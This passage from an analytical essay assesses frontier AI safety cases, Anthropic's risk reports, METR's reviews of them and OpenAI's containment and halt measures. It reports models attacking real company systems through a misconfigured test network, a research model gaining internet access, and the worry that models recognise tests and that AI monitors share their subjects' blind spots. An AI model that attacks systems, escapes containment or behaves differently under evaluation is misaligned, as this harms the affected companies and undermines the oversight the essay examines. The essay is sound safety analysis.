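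Listing "the test environment has no internet access" as an assumption could have exposed this problem much earlier. The assumption is precise, easy to falsify and quick to check, since a script could try to reach an outside address before each run. The partner that built all four evaluations is the obvious choice to be responsible for it.

The mistake also made the results harder to interpret. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated shows something different from one that realises the company is real and carries on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that claim. A safety case about alignment has to establish why the models attacked real systems, and the misconfigured network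 explains only how they could reach them.

### How many legs the argument has

Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four grounds: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the particular processes that produced the current models, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Individually, two of these grounds make misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" and two make it "unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from all four is reasonable if they are independent enough.

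A new model's test results and experience with earlier models could easily share a weakness. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if their developer would have noticed misalignment, and the developer would have looked for it largely with earlier versions of the same tests. If models can recognise those tests, the old and new results are wrong for the same reason, and another test of the same kind would hardly help.

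Evidence that fails in other ways would add more. Evidence of limited capability is one example, as long as the capability tests don't also depend on the model's cooperation. Other examples are records of what models did in real use and investigations by outsiders who choose their own methods. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Both are sensible ways to get through a lot of text, but they add less than they seem to, because a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

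### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments, and has more than once accepted the conclusion while rejecting the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The argument did not cover the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

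The company's report reached a sound conclusion but didn't establish it. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic's August report went further, and its reviewers reached a similar verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public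 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their most serious criticism was that they were not confident the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A method with that fault gives little information even when its answer is right. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the risk is low, and the method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. The report raises the reader's odds from 9 to 1 to

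9 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 10.7 to 1,

which is a probability of about 91%. The reader has learned almost nothing from it.

The agreement is also short-lived, because it rests mainly on the models' limited capability. It covers the July models and weakens with each more capable successor. In the shuttle example, this would be like the assessor approving the shuttle because it was slow, while doubting that its brakes worked, when the operator planned to raise the speed every few months.

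The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Whether to call them safety cases

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation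 of misalignment incidents. Applying safety cases to training answers part of the York critique, since training comes well before release.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews both before a model moves from research to staff use and before its release. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

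An assessor can check the 35-second claim easily, because anyone with access can time it. But like the shuttle's braking distance, it covers only what happens after the order is given. A safety case also needs the equivalent of the detection distance, which is the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order. If that takes an hour, the 35 seconds add only about 1% to the delay. The containment tests need a similar supporting claim, that the models doing the testing are trying as hard as an attacker would.

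Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, so that companies and reviewers can learn how. Using the name also helps because a company that says it has a safety case invites comparison with the nuclear and railway industries. The York researchers could criticise the field so specifically because it had accepted that comparison. Feakins and colleagues want to keep safety cases for frontier AI but add the missing methods. If developers don't add them, Feakins and colleagues think the practice of presenting evidence at release should be called something else.

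Cotra, who works with METR, thinks the discussion of checking safety cases has advanced further than the science. Cotra considers companies' current claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove, and would focus first on producing evidence, with outsiders testing hypotheses and publishing as much of the data as they can. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

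The disagreement is mostly about the order of work, and Cotra has the stronger position for now. Drafting a structured argument can help a company discover which evidence it lacks, so there is no reason to wait. But boards and regulators will take the name "safety case" to mean that the argument can support a decision, and METR's reviews show that the published arguments can't yet do this without outside evidence. Anthropic's own title, "risk report", is more accurate.

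Secrecy makes it harder to turn a risk report into a defensible safety case. METR saw a large amount of private data when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.
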